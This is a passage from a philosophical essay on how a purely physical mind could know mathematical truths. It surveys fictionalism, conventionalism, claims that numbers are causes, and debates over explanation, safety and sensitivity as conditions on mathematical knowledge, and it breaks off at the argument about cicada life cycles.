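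A conservative theory need not be true, but it must be more than consistent. Arithmetic with the added axiom that there are at least a million apples is consistent, but it isn't conservative, because we could use it to derive something new about apples. *Nominalism and the Contingency of Abstract Objects* (1992) compares Field's attitude to Bas van Fraassen's view of physics. Van Fraassen thinks scientists can accept a theory about electrons while believing only what it implies about observable things, and Field thinks we can accept a mathematical theory while believing only that it is conservative.

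Conservativeness helps only if we can state our premises without numbers, and physicists state theirs with numbers. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, relates the force between two bodies to their masses and the distance between them, all of which are real numbers. Field therefore rewrote Newton's theory in terms of points of spacetime and relations between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Alasdair Urquhart doubts that the method extends to the curved spacetime of modern physics. David Malament doubts that it extends to quantum mechanics, where it might only replace numbers with merely possible states or with propositions, which are no easier for Field to accept. Field's original version also used a strong logic that he later thought it best to avoid. In a weaker logic, his version matches Newton's only partially,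 as he conceded in 2005.

Even simple statements can be hard to make without numbers or sets. Nelson Goodman and Quine proposed a way to say "There are more cats than dogs" using only physical things and their parts. Pruss and Jeřábek show that the proposal fails when individuals overlap, as conjoined twins do, and prove that nobody can repair it with the resources Goodman and Quine allowed themselves.

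Many fictionalists don't try to rewrite physics without numbers. Balaguer argues that numbers would cause nothing even if they existed, so the physical world could be exactly as physicists describe it even if there were no numbers. On this view, physicists use numbers only as a convenient way to describe the world. Stephen Yablo compares "The number of Martian moons is 2" to "The average mum has 2.4 children", which nobody takes to be about a particular woman. Critics reply that numbers also help to explain physical events. Himelright, in *Reassessing the Explanatory Indispensability Argument*, answers that these critics set too high a standard for showing that science can do without mathematical objects.

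### What a fictionalist can know

If Field is right, nobody knows that 641 is prime, since nobody can know what isn't true. The opponent of naturalism can fairly say that a view which denies people's knowledge of arithmetic has lost the argument. But fictionalists think that a student who works through Euclid's proof does learn that the theorem follows from certain assumptions. Field's 1984 paper "Is Mathematical Knowledge Just Logical Knowledge?" discusses this idea, and Maddy has more recently defended a similar one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Enhanced if-thenism". On this view, mathematicians work out what follows from their axioms, and also use great skill in choosing axioms worth starting from.

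An opponent of naturalism can then make the same argument about logical facts. People know that Euclid's theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic. That fact doesn't seem to be physical, and it is no easier to see how it could cause anything than how a mathematical fact could. This argument is close to Reppert's version of the argument from reason, and it fits Clarke-Doane's point that the reliability challenge doesn't depend on special objects. Fictionalists are somewhat better off than platonists, because they don't have to explain how anyone learned about an abstract realm. But they still have to explain how a physical creature can be right about what follows from what.

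Conventionalists answer that people made up logic and mathematics, and that mathematical truths are true because of the rules we have adopted for using words and symbols. In the first half of the twentieth century, A. J. Ayer and Hempel defended views of this kind, arguing that mathematical statements are true by virtue of their meanings. Unlike fictionalists, conventionalists can accept the premise that people know some mathematics. They can say that the child knows that 641 is prime because she knows how we use "641" and "prime". That knowledge fits with naturalism, because conventions are human habits that children learn from their parents and teachers.

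It is hard to explain mathematical truth by convention, because we don't seem to decide what our conventions lead to. People decided how chess pieces move, but players had to find out that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. Likewise, people decided what "prime" means, but then had to find out whether 641 is prime. In 1936 Quine raised a further problem for anyone who wants to explain logic itself by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, so we can't have adopted them one at a time. We would have to adopt general rules and infer the particular truths from them, which already requires logic.

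A determined conventionalist could reply that every new result is a fresh decision. This would imply that a child who botches the long division and concludes that 641 is divisible by 7 has made no mistake and has only decided differently from everyone else, which is very hard to believe.

### Mathematics in the physical world

If mathematical facts are physical, there is no special puzzle about how they affect a physical mind. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that "2+3=5" is a very general truth about physical things. If we push a pile of two pebbles together with a pile of three, we get a pile of five. We learn this by seeing it happen over and over, just as we learn that unsupported stones fall.

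In her early work, Maddy held that we can literally see some sets. On her view, when a man opens a carton and sees that there are three eggs in it, he sees the set of eggs, which is located where the eggs are. The set has exactly three members. The lump of matter in the carton is also a huge number of molecules, and nothing about the lump makes "three" a better description of it than that number, so the set isn't just the lump. Maddy suggested that children's brains learn to pick out small sets much as they learn to pick out objects.

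This gives us a natural way to learn about small numbers, but it is a strange kind of seeing. The set whose only member is a particular egg is in the same place as the egg and looks exactly like it. The same is true of the set whose only member is *that* set, and so on forever. It is unclear how a brain would tell these apart. Juvshik, in *Relativity and the Causal Efficacy of Abstract Objects*, raises a related difficulty about sets with one member in space and one outside it, such as the set of a person and the number four. If sets are where their members are, such a set seems to be both concrete and abstract. The Stanford entry on fictionalism classes Maddy's view as an unusual kind of platonism, because her sets are in space and time but aren't physical.

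Aristotelian realists start from properties instead of objects. Aristotle thought that shapes and quantities exist in the things that have them, and the philosopher James Franklin holds that mathematics is the study of such properties, including ratio, symmetry and continuity. We can see that one tree is twice as tall as another, or that a butterfly's wings are symmetrical. The trees and wings are physical, and we see them because light from them reaches our eyes. This seems a good account of how people first came to do mathematics.

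It accounts less well for what mathematicians do now. In 2024 a computer search found a prime with more than 41 million digits. That prime is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Set theorists go much further. Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, so we can start with the infinite set of whole numbers, take the set of all its subsets, then the set of all that set's subsets, and get a larger infinity each time.

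The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism in mathematics estimates how many of these infinities could fit into the physical world. It counts every point of spacetime and every region, however scattered, and allows for a small infinity of things at each. Even then, the total is no greater than the limit we approach by repeating Cantor's step once for each whole number. Standard set theory requires sets far larger than that, so there aren't enough physical things for it to describe. The shortage is greater still if numbers are ideas, since human beings have had only finitely many.

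A naturalist could accept only as much mathematics as the physical world has room for. But as the same entry points out, the size of spacetime is contingent. If mathematics is true because spacetime happens to be big enough, it might have been false, but most people think mathematical truths could not have been false.

An Aristotelian can reply that mathematicians study the structures that physical things *could* have, whether or not anything has them. Similarly, we can say that a particular shade of blue would be lighter than navy even if nothing has that shade. This reply covers the huge sets, if they are possible, and makes mathematical truths necessary again. But a structure that nothing has can't affect anyone's senses, so the Aristotelian must still accept facts about such structures that seem to cause nothing.

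The physicist and philosopher László Szabó avoids this problem by changing what mathematical facts are about. *The Nature of Mathematics Given Physicalism* (Vinding 2018), a student thesis that defends a physicalist account of mathematics, sets out his view. Szabó is a formalist, so he takes mathematics to consist of operations on meaningless symbols. He holds that these symbols and the mechanisms for operating on them are always physical, such as ink on paper or currents in a computer. In his view, a mathematician who proves a theorem from some axioms has discovered a fact about one of these physical systems.

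Infinite sets are no problem for Szabó, because the symbol for an infinite set takes up no more paper than any other. There is also no mystery about how ink affects a brain. The drawback is that Euclid's theorem becomes a string of marks that we can derive from other strings, and is no longer about primes. This leaves Szabó with Benacerraf's question of why being derivable should make a statement true. Szabó also has to say what makes it a fact that no derivation leads from the axioms of arithmetic to "0 = 1", including derivations too long for anyone ever to write down, which are not part of the physical world. He can appeal to what the system would do if it ran for long enough, but then the mathematics depends on what is possible as well as on what is physical. And Vinding accepts that on this account our belief that mathematics holds everywhere rests partly on induction, like our belief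 that copper conducts electricity everywhere.

### Numbers as causes

Some platonists deny that abstract objects are causally idle. Juvshik notes that philosophers more often assume that abstract objects are idle than argue for it. Some everyday examples also seem to count against it. If a symphony is an abstract object that many orchestras can perform, people seem to hear abstract objects all the time.

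Benjamin Callard argued in 2007 that numbers could act directly on our brains. People find this absurd, he thought, because they assume that a cause must touch its effect, exchange energy with it, or exist in time. Callard argued that these are at most facts about familiar causes, not requirements for being a cause. For example, it makes sense for one physical object to act on another across empty space, so causes don't need to touch their effects. He concluded that there is no contradiction in supposing that numbers "impart energy to us" while remaining unchanged. Montero (2022), in *Mathematical platonism and the causal relevance of abstracta*, also aims to make room for abstract objects to be causally relevant.

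Park (2018), in *Can Mathematical Objects Be Causally Efficacious?*, objects that Callard has shown at most that numbers could affect brains. We can't explain why an apple fell by saying that there *could* be a force between it and the Earth. Likewise, to explain how people actually know mathematics, a platonist needs numbers that actually affect brains. Callard's argument does count against anyone who accepts the isolation premise because they find the alternative inconceivable, but it gives us no reason to believe the alternative. If numbers did add energy to brains, a physiologist could in principle find more energy in a working brain than food and oxygen had supplied, and nobody has found such a surplus.

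Park also asks why numbers should affect brains and not rocks, and where a neuroscientist should look for a cause that has no location. Callard compares the influence of numbers on brains to action at a distance, but Park points out that a number is not at any distance from a brain. In later work, Park adds that neither observation nor pure reasoning gives us grounds to believe in such causes. He also objects that suggesting something in between carries the influence from numbers to brains only adds to the mystery.

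A naturalist might accept that numbers act on neurons and call the numbers physical. John Searle takes this attitude to God, suggesting that if God existed, we would add a divine force to the four known to physics. Callard replies, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *On an Emergent Neutral Ontology* (2013), that this leaves naturalism without content, because no discovery could count against it. He is right, but his own proposal that numbers act on neurons also creates a problem for naturalists, because the usual argument for physicalism relies on causal closure. If a number makes a neuron fire when no physical cause would have been enough, causal closure is false. If a physical cause was enough, the number seems to have been unnecessary.

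Juvshik offers a more general argument against abstract causes. A cause must be in time, because causing something involves happening before it, or at least happening at some time. Several philosophers who believe in abstract causes grant this, and hold that such objects exist in time but not in space. That might have made sense in Newton's physics, which treated space and time as separate. In relativity there is only one kind of separation between events, a distance in spacetime, so anything with a position in time also has a position in spacetime, and nothing in spacetime is abstract. It doesn't help to reply that relativity might have been false, because the question is about brains in this universe, where the evidence for relativity is very good. Callard has a better answer. He argued that existing in time is not part of what it is to be a cause, though it is then hard to say what "cause"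 means.

McGinn accepts that mathematical causation would be mysterious but thinks that all causation is. He treats mathematical causation as wholly unlike pushing or pulling, and half-jokingly calls the force involved "mathemity", which he defines as whatever it is about numbers that enables them to produce belief. This names what we wanted explained without explaining it. Newton couldn't say what gravity was either when he proposed it, but he could say how strong it was at any distance, and astronomers could check.

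The biologist Michael Levin makes a bolder proposal. *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (Levin 2025) describes a "structured, non-physical space of patterns" that includes the properties of mathematical objects and perhaps also patterns of anatomy and behaviour. Levin suggests that these patterns constrain physics and enable biology, and he hopes researchers will find this more fruitful than calling new forms "emergent". His biological evidence, presented in other work, includes xenobots, small clumps of living frog cells that swim and gather loose cells into new clumps. Natural selection never favoured frogs for doing this, so Levin asks where the pattern came from. But selection for one ability often produces others as a by-product, and the cells' physical properties may be enough to explain what they do. The experiments show that cells can do surprising things, but they don't test whether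 a non-physical space is involved.

### Causes that could not have been absent

We usually identify causes by comparing cases. For example, windows that have rocks thrown at them break more often than windows that don't. We can't make this kind of comparison with the fact that 641 is prime, because it is prime in every case. So if that fact does act on every brain all the time, it is unclear what would be different if it didn't.

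Dickson (2021), in *Mathematical Causation*, argues that mathematical facts can be causes. In his example, a mother has 23 strawberries and three children who refuse to eat cut fruit. She can't share the strawberries equally because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Dickson compares this to a tree that falls across one channel of a river and causes the water to take another by blocking the first. He holds that the fact about 23 likewise causes the strawberries to be shared unequally by ruling out equal shares. He relies on James Woodward's account, on which one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. If someone had removed the tree, the water would have taken its old course, and if 23 had been divisible by 3, the mother would have shared the strawberries equally.

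The second statement is a counterpossible, an "if it had been so" statement whose "if" part could not have been true. Many philosophers think that all counterpossibles are trivially true, which would make them useless for this purpose. Dickson replies with a pair of examples. If 23 had been divisible by 3, a calculator would have been able to do the division. It seems plainly wrong to say that it would *not* have been able to. He adds that scientists also make such statements, for instance that diamond would conduct electricity better if it were not covalently bonded. This is arguably a counterpossible, since a substance without those bonds wouldn't be diamond, yet it tells us something about diamond.

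These examples make it plausible that some counterpossibles are informative, but they don't show that the fact about 23 is a cause. Woodward's test requires an intervention that changes the supposed cause, and nothing could make 23 divisible by 3. Dickson therefore has to allow impossible interventions, but the test was attractive because it tied causes to things we could change.

A necessary fact also can't explain why something happens at one time and not another. On Monday the child has no opinion about 641, and on Tuesday, after nine divisions, she believes it is prime. The number is the same on both days, so her divisions made the difference. At most, the fact that 641 is prime is a constant condition that limits the results correct divisions can have. Dickson allows that readers who won't call this causing may call it a genuine kind of dependence, and he thinks even that would help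 to explain mathematical knowledge. If those readers are right, numbers cause nothing and the causal isolation premise still holds, but the explanatory premise is in doubt.

Field could object to the example itself. We can say without numbers that there are exactly 23 strawberries, just as we did with the apples, and it follows by logic alone that three children can't have equal shares. When the mother deals out the strawberries and finds two left over, she has run into a real limit on what she can do, and she would have run into it even if the number 23 did not exist.

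## Whether knowledge requires that the facts explain the beliefs

Koons's example of a drug that produces random mathematical convictions becomes more persuasive if the person who takes it finds out what has happened. Suppose a woman wakes up certain that 8,191 is prime. She is right, though to confirm it by hand she would have to divide by all 24 primes below 90. Then she learns that somebody put the drug in her drink the night before, and that its maker chose the number by drawing digits from a hat. She ought to give up her belief, at least until she has done the divisions. She has lost her only reason for thinking that the number is prime, even though nothing she has learned suggests that it isn't.

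The explanatory form of the link premise accounts for this well. The fact that 8,191 is prime had nothing to do with why she believed it, so she never knew it, and now that she realises this, she should give up the belief. A naturalist who thinks that mathematical facts can't explain anything in a physical mind seems to be in the same position about all of arithmetic.

### Why an explanatory condition is attractive

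In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) defend a principle much like the link premise. Their main subject is ethics, but they also apply the principle to mathematics. In one of their examples, a person consults a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, to find out who has a crush on her. When she realises that the facts about who likes her didn't influence its answers, she should drop the beliefs she got from it. They hold that this discovery undermines her beliefs directly, without first having to show that the beliefs were unreliable.

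Their principle also allows for beliefs that explain the facts, as when a man's confidence that he will sleep well helps him to sleep. This doesn't help a platonist, because nobody's beliefs make 8,191 prime. The philosophers Kieran Setiya and Matt Lutz have proposed similar conditions. The moral version of the problem comes from the mathematical one, and Lutz traces it back to Benacerraf in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*.

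Korman and Locke's principle is about when it is rational to go on believing something. The link premise doesn't simply follow from it, because that premise is about knowledge and applies even to people who have never wondered where their beliefs come from. A man who reads the time from a working clock knows what time it is, even if there is an unread note in the next room with a false warning that the clock is broken. If he read the note, he would have to suspend judgement.

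In *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, Faraci (2019) starts from the idea that a belief which is true only by coincidence isn't knowledge. In one example, Leo opens a normally accurate textbook, sees 89 on a list headed "Some Prime Numbers" and comes to believe that 89 is prime. He is right, but the list is mislabelled and really consists of Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it (34 + 55 = 89). Lisa divides 89 by its possible factors and finds that only 1 and 89 work. Only Leo is right by coincidence. If mathematical facts cause nothing, the difference can't be that the fact caused Lisa's belief. Faraci concludes that the fact that 89 is prime must explain Lisa's belief in some non-causal way, and that it doesn't explain Leo's.

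The example shows that Leo lacks something, but it is less clear that this is an explanation of his belief by the fact. Lisa's method gives the right answer for any number if she carries it out properly, whereas Leo could just as easily have used a list like his to conclude that 55 is prime. We can describe that difference without saying that the fact about 89 explains anything. Faraci thinks that if we came to suspect that Lisa's belief could not be connected to the fact, we would start to wonder whether she was right by coincidence after all. Perhaps some of us would, but others would be more confident of Lisa's division than of any theory about what connects her with the number.

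### Knowledge of the future

Knowing today that there will be ice in the freezer tomorrow is a problem for an explanatory condition on knowledge as well as a causal one, because tomorrow's ice can't explain today's belief. The usual repair is to let the fact and the belief share an explanation, which here is the working freezer. Similarly, the Earth's rotation explains both why the Sun will rise tomorrow and why it rose on all the past mornings that led people to expect it.

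Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, argue that this repair is too permissive, because almost any two facts share an explanation if we go back far enough. Suppose a woman reads that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, and then learns that the book's author made everything up. The Big Bang helps to explain both the wildlife of Namibia and the author's inventions, but that doesn't justify keeping her belief.

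Excluding remote explanations isn't enough either. In another of their examples, whenever Jack hears that a proton has gone through a cloud chamber (a device that makes the paths of particles visible), he tends to believe that there is a streak in the chamber. He is right, and the proton explains both the streak and his belief. Then he learns that a neuroscientist who knew no physics implanted this tendency in him just because "proton" and "streak" sounded nice. Jack should clearly stop trusting the tendency, even though his belief and the streak still have a shared explanation.

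In their earlier paper, Korman and Locke suggested that *some* facts from the same domain must explain the belief, as past sunrises explain beliefs about future ones. This is close to the link premise, which concerns facts "of a given kind". Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, objects that the principle is implausible on a narrow reading and doesn't threaten the views it was meant to challenge on a wide one. Korman and Locke have since dropped it, because every fact belongs to many domains and they see no principled way to choose among them. For example, that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fact about tomorrow as well as about sunrises, and no fact about tomorrow explains what anyone believes today.

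They now propose that a belief is in trouble when the person isn't entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons support it, given everything else she ought to accept. The woman who expects ice treats the freezer's past performance as her reason, and it supports her belief well. Explanation still matters, because on their view a person can treat a fact as a reason only if that fact is part of why she believes what she does.

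None of these repairs obviously helps a naturalist who accepts the isolation premise. The facts that explain why 641 is prime are presumably mathematical too, such as the fact that 641 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 4. If mathematical facts can't affect a physical mind, these facts can't explain the child's belief, so her belief and the fact that 641 is prime have no shared explanation. If Korman and Locke are right about what treating a fact as a reason involves, she can't treat the fact about the remainder as a reason either. She could treat the marks on her paper as reasons, since they are physical, but they support a conclusion about 641 only when combined with a claim that connects marks with numbers, and that claim is partly mathematical.

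### Safety

Clarke-Doane explains the pill differently. He proposes a principle called Modal Security, according to which information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. (Direct evidence that the beliefs are false doesn't count as undermining them in his sense.) A belief is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief by the same method. It is sensitive if the person would not have held it, using that method, had it been false. If Modal Security is true, learning that the facts don't explain our beliefs is no reason to give them up unless it casts doubt on their safety or sensitivity.

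Clarke-Doane points out that a true belief can fail to be safe in two ways. The facts could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or the belief could easily have been different while the facts stayed the same. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot fail in the first way if arithmetic is necessary. As for the second, it is hard to imagine how an ordinary person could easily have come to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made our most basic mathematical beliefs more or less inevitable. If so, the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is safe whether or not the fact explains it.

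Clarke-Doane extends this argument to advanced mathematics. If our basic beliefs are safe, and mathematicians reach their theories from them by reasoning that could not easily have led them astray, the theories are safe as well. The inference does not cover every mathematical claim, and it probably should not. One exception is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Neither the hypothesis nor its negation seems to belong to the best systematic account of our mathematical beliefs, and Clarke-Doane observes that platonists typically decline to endorse either.

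The woman who took the pill, by contrast, was at risk of forming a false belief, even though 8,191 could not have failed to be prime. The maker of the pill could easily have drawn 8,193, which is 3 times 2,731, and the same method would then have led her to believe falsely that 8,193 was prime. Safety has to cover similar beliefs, because otherwise any belief that somebody was bound to hold about a necessary truth would count as safe. Clarke-Doane can therefore say, without the link premise, that her discovery undermines her belief by showing that it was not safe.

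### Sensitivity and impossible suppositions

The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is sensitive if people would not have held it had 2 + 2 not been 4. On the standard account, a statement about what would have happened is about possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If it had rained, the match would have stopped" is true if the match stops in the rainy worlds that are most like the actual one. But there is no possible world where 2 + 2 isn't 4, so no world can be a counterexample to a statement that begins "If 2 + 2 had not been 4". On this account, every such statement is therefore true, including both the statement that nobody would have believed that 2 + 2 = 4 and the statement that everybody would.

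The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is therefore sensitive, but so is every belief in a necessary truth, including the one that came from the pill. David Lewis remarked that believing a necessary truth is an infallible way of being right, however one came to believe it. Philosophers often quote this to defend mathematical knowledge. Faraci notes that they tend to leave out the previous sentence, where Lewis says it makes little sense to demand an infallible method for such truths because the demand is too easy to meet.

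Korman and Locke use an example to show that trivial sensitivity does little to defend a belief. Lois has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true, which means that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She then discovers that a hypnotist gave her this intuition after tossing a coin to choose between it and the opposite one. It would be absurd for her to reply that the conjecture is true, and therefore necessarily true, so she would not have believed it if it had been false.

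Some philosophers reject the standard account of counterpossibles and add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Counterpossibles can then be false. Field thinks that if the axiom of choice, a standard axiom about sets, were false, some infinite sets would not be comparable in size. It would be wrong to say they would all still be comparable. On this approach, it is a real question whether we would still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 if it were false.

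But the answer depends on which impossible world we consider. Gideon Rosen asks us to imagine one without numbers. Since numbers cause nothing, our brains would be the same and we would still believe in arithmetic, so on that supposition our beliefs are not sensitive. Faraci instead imagines that 89 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Lisa would then have found it by division and would not have believed that 89 was prime, while Leo would still have found 89 on his list. The same problem arises for "2 + 2 = 4". If 2 + 2 were 5, two apples and two more might make five apples, and people would surely notice. Or they might still make four, and nobody would notice that the sum of the numbers was different. It isn't obvious which of these worlds is more like ours, and allowing impossible worlds doesn't settle it.

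Clarke-Doane has another reason not to demand this richer kind of sensitivity. Most people believe that when atoms are arranged in the shape of a car, they make up a car. Some philosophers hold that there are only the atoms. Whichever view is true is probably necessarily true. If the atoms did not make up a car, they would still reflect light in the same way, and we would still believe there was a car in front of us. Korman makes the same point about trees. So if mathematical knowledge requires sensitivity in impossible worlds, knowledge of cars and trees presumably does too, and we would have to give up both.

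Even ordinary knowledge doesn't always require sensitivity. Suppose you know that Omar has new shoes, and infer that you are not mistaken about this. If you had been mistaken, you would still have thought that you weren't, so your second belief is not sensitive. Yet it seems to be knowledge. Korman and Locke take this example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel and conclude that any plausible version of Modal Security has to rely on safety.

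### Beliefs that were bound to be true

In another version of the pill story, the maker has only ever produced pills for 8,191, because that was his childhood house number, and he puts one in the drink of every guest at his hotel. The woman could not easily have ended up believing anything else about 8,191, and 8,191 is necessarily prime, so her belief seems safe. Yet she should surely still give it up when she learns where it came from.

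Korman and Locke describe a similar case. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers hearing from a mathematician that someone has proved it. He then learns that the person who told him belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants, who don't know or care whether a proof exists but are determined to tell people that one does. They had singled Fred out, and they always convince the people they target. Fred could not easily have failed to believe the theorem, and the theorem could not have been false, but he no longer has any good reason to believe it.

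Clarke-Doane discusses a machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. It got stuck and called the last five sentences valid regardless of what they were. All five happened to be valid, so its outputs were true, and it could not easily have given different ones. He replies that the machine could easily have been working on other sentences, and would then have got them wrong. He could say much the same about the hotel, since the method "believe whatever a stranger's pill makes you believe" could easily lead to falsehoods.

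That answer depends on how we describe the method. "Believe what a stranger's pill makes you believe" is unreliable, but "believe what the 8,191 pill makes you believe" never goes wrong. Clarke-Doane concedes that there is no agreed way to choose between such descriptions. If we choose the first because it gives the right verdict about the woman, we are using the verdict to support the theory of safety, when the theory was supposed to support the verdict.

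Faraci tries to block this response with an example. Eula has good reason to trust something called the Source, and she consults it about which numbers are prime. The Source puts out numbers at random, and they all happen to be prime. Faraci stipulates that in every possible world, Eula consults the Source and it gives the same answers. Her beliefs could not have been false, but Faraci holds that they are true only by coincidence. It is hard to see in what sense the Source is random if its answers could not have been different, so our reactions to the example may be weak evidence.

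A better reason to think that coincidence isn't always about what could easily have happened comes from mathematics itself. On a calculator, the digits 1 to 9 form a square. We can make a six-digit number by running along any row, column or diagonal and then back again, as in 789,987 or 159,951. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides every one of them. This looks like a coincidence but isn't. The digits in each line go up or down by equal steps, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

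100,000*a* + 10,000(*a* + *d*) + 1,000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*,

which comes to 1,221(91*a* + 10*d*), and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. By contrast, the decimal expansion of the number *e* begins 2.718281828, and mathematicians regard the immediate repetition of "1828" as a coincidence.

Neither result could have been different. Faraci, who takes these examples from the philosopher Marc Lange, thinks they differ because a single explanation covers all sixteen calculator numbers. On this view, a belief is true by coincidence if neither the belief nor the fact explains the other and no unified explanation covers both. Joining two separate explanations with "and" doesn't make a unified one. If two friends run into each other in Minsk, one on sabbatical and the other on holiday, citing both reasons doesn't make their meeting less of a coincidence. The meeting is less surprising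 if both came for the same conference.

Clarke-Doane finds it hard to see how information could oblige us to give up a belief without casting doubt on our judgement that the belief was bound to be true. Korman and Locke reply that information can do so by taking away our reasons for that judgement. The hotel guest's only reason for thinking that her belief was bound to be true is that she thinks 8,191 is prime, and her only basis for thinking that was the pill. What she has learned leaves her unable to tell whether her belief could easily have been false, though it doesn't show that it could.

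That seems right about the guest. It is less clear that a mathematician is in her position, because a mathematician has proofs and not just a feeling of certainty. Korman and Locke could answer that proofs have to start from axioms. If the facts about numbers and sets play no part in why mathematicians accept their axioms, it is fair to ask why belief in the axioms is any better supported than a belief caused by the pill.

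### How mathematicians might be right without help from the facts

Several philosophers have tried to show that mathematicians' beliefs would tend to be true, or at least reasonable, even if numbers had no influence on them. In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Balaguer (1995) relies on full-blooded platonism, the view that every possible mathematical object exists. He admits that he couldn't know about a remote village in Nepal, one of Field's examples, without any source of information. But if every *possible* Nepalese village existed, he says, you could know about one just by imagining it, since a village of exactly that kind would exist. On his view, we can know about mathematical objects this way because every possible one does exist.

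His argument has three main premises. People are fairly good at telling consistent theories from inconsistent ones, and they can do this without contact with mathematical objects. Mathematicians generally accept a theory only when they have some reason to think it consistent. And every consistent mathematical theory is true of some objects. It follows that the theories mathematicians accept are usually true.

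One might object that mathematicians who have never heard of Balaguer's view are still right only by luck. He answers that he only has to explain why their methods work, not show that they know why, just as an account of the senses can assume there is a physical world for them to detect.

The main difficulty is that Balaguer makes it very easy for a mathematical belief to be true. Set theorists who accept the continuum hypothesis and set theorists who reject it would both be right, about different sets. Many people can accept that, but the arithmetical case is harder to accept. Balaguer counts even a single sentence as a theory, and "641 is divisible by 7" doesn't contradict itself, so presumably it is true of some objects. A child who reaches that answer is wrong only because it conflicts with the rest of the arithmetic she accepts. Her mistake is then about consistency, and Balaguer still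 has to explain how a physical creature judges consistency correctly. Korman and Locke add that if he concedes that the objects don't explain anyone's beliefs about them, he has already given up the right to rely on those beliefs.

David Enoch's proposal comes from ethics. Korman and Locke illustrate this sort of view with the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Feeding children helps them survive, which explains why evolution favoured people who thought it was good. Given that survival is good, it also explains why feeding children is good. A third factor therefore explains both the belief and the moral fact, even though the fact has no influence on the belief.

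To carry this over to mathematics, we need something that explains both why 2 + 2 = 4 and why people believe it. The obvious candidate is the fact that whenever there are two things of some kind and two others, there are four. This helps explain why people believe the equation, but platonists don't usually think it explains why the equation is true, since they hold that 2 + 2 would be 4 even if there were nothing to count. The axioms of set theory are harder still, because it isn't clear that anything explains them.

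Even a third factor that explains both a belief and the fact believed may not be enough to defend the belief. In Jack's case, the proton explained both the streak and his belief about it, but that belief was still in doubt once he knew where his tendency to form such beliefs had come from. He could work out the proton's role only by relying on that same tendency. Someone who defends her moral beliefs by assuming that survival is good is open to the same objection.

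Quine answered that observation supports mathematics indirectly. According to his holism, we never test a scientific claim alone. Astronomers use laws of motion, measurements and mathematics to predict an eclipse, and if it occurs on time, it confirms all of them together. Numbers don't have to affect our brains for observation to support mathematics in this way. On this view, we have much the same kind of evidence for numbers as for electrons.

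The philosopher Elliott Sober has objected that observations don't test mathematics the way they test the rest of a scientific theory. If an eclipse came ten minutes late, astronomers would look for a mistake in their measurements or their physics, and nobody would conclude that arithmetic was false. It is hard to see why successful predictions should support arithmetic if failed ones never count against it. Quine's account also explains little about mathematics that scientists don't use. And even if it gives us a reason to believe in numbers, it doesn't explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable, which is what Field asked for.

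In 1973 Mark Steiner suggested that mathematical truths are part of the best explanation of our believing them. Something causes our mathematical beliefs, and a complete scientific theory of how it does so would include the axioms of number theory, as every scientific theory does. Korman and Locke reply that mathematical truths play the wrong role in this explanation. If you see a book on a table, the fact that the lights are on helps explain why you believe there is a book there, but it is not your reason for believing it. If mathematical facts are only in the background of every explanation, as the lights are here, mathematicians may never respond to them as reasons.

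### A reliable mathematician whose beliefs owe nothing to the facts

Suppose a mathematician has proved hundreds of theorems, all of them true. She could not easily have gone wrong, because she is careful and was well taught. But mathematical facts play no part in explaining any of her beliefs.

Anyone who accepts the link premise has to say that this mathematician doesn't know a single theorem, even those she has checked a dozen times. If the isolation premise is also true and minds are purely physical, her situation is typical of mathematicians. Opponents of naturalism take this to show that minds are not purely physical. But they also have to explain what is wrong with her beliefs. Pointing to the pill isn't enough, because she has proofs, which the hotel guest lacked.

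Clarke-Doane can say that she probably knows her theorems. Many philosophers would count a justified, true belief as knowledge if it is both safe and sensitive, and hers may well be. He would add that she has no reason to worry when she learns that the facts had no influence on her. But other people can use the same defence. As he acknowledges, a believer who could not easily have had different religious beliefs could argue that they are safe and sensitive, provided that religious truths are necessary if they are true at all. He says this doesn't show that such beliefs, or mathematical ones, are justified or even true.

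A naturalist could also doubt that such a mathematician is possible. When she checks a proof, she accepts each line because it follows from the ones before. If that is literally true, a fact about what follows from what is part of why she believes the theorem, and we were wrong to say that the facts don't help explain her beliefs. Faraci would presumably say this about her, as about Lisa. A naturalist who gives this reply can accept the link premise, but must reject the isolation premise and explain how a fact about what follows from what can make a difference to a brain.

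## Whether mathematical facts explain physical events

Brains are physical, so if mathematical facts explain nothing physical, they explain nothing that happens in a brain, and the explanatory isolation premise is true. But if they help explain events outside the mind, defenders of the premise have to say why brains should be an exception.

Scientists use mathematics in their explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* mentions Halley's comet, which orbits the Sun about every 75 years. Astronomers need mathematics to calculate this period, but gravity and the comet's motion seem to explain it fully. The dispute is over cases where a fact of pure mathematics appears to be part of the reason something happened.

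### Cicadas

Some North American cicadas spend 13 years underground, and others 17, before they emerge together, mate and die. Both numbers are prime, and Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, argues that this is not a coincidence. One hypothesis is that the cicadas' ancestors lived among predators that also appeared only every few years. It holds that soil temperature and other conditions kept the cicadas' cycles between 12 and 18 years, and that within this range natural selection favoured cicadas whose cycles coincided least often with the predators'.

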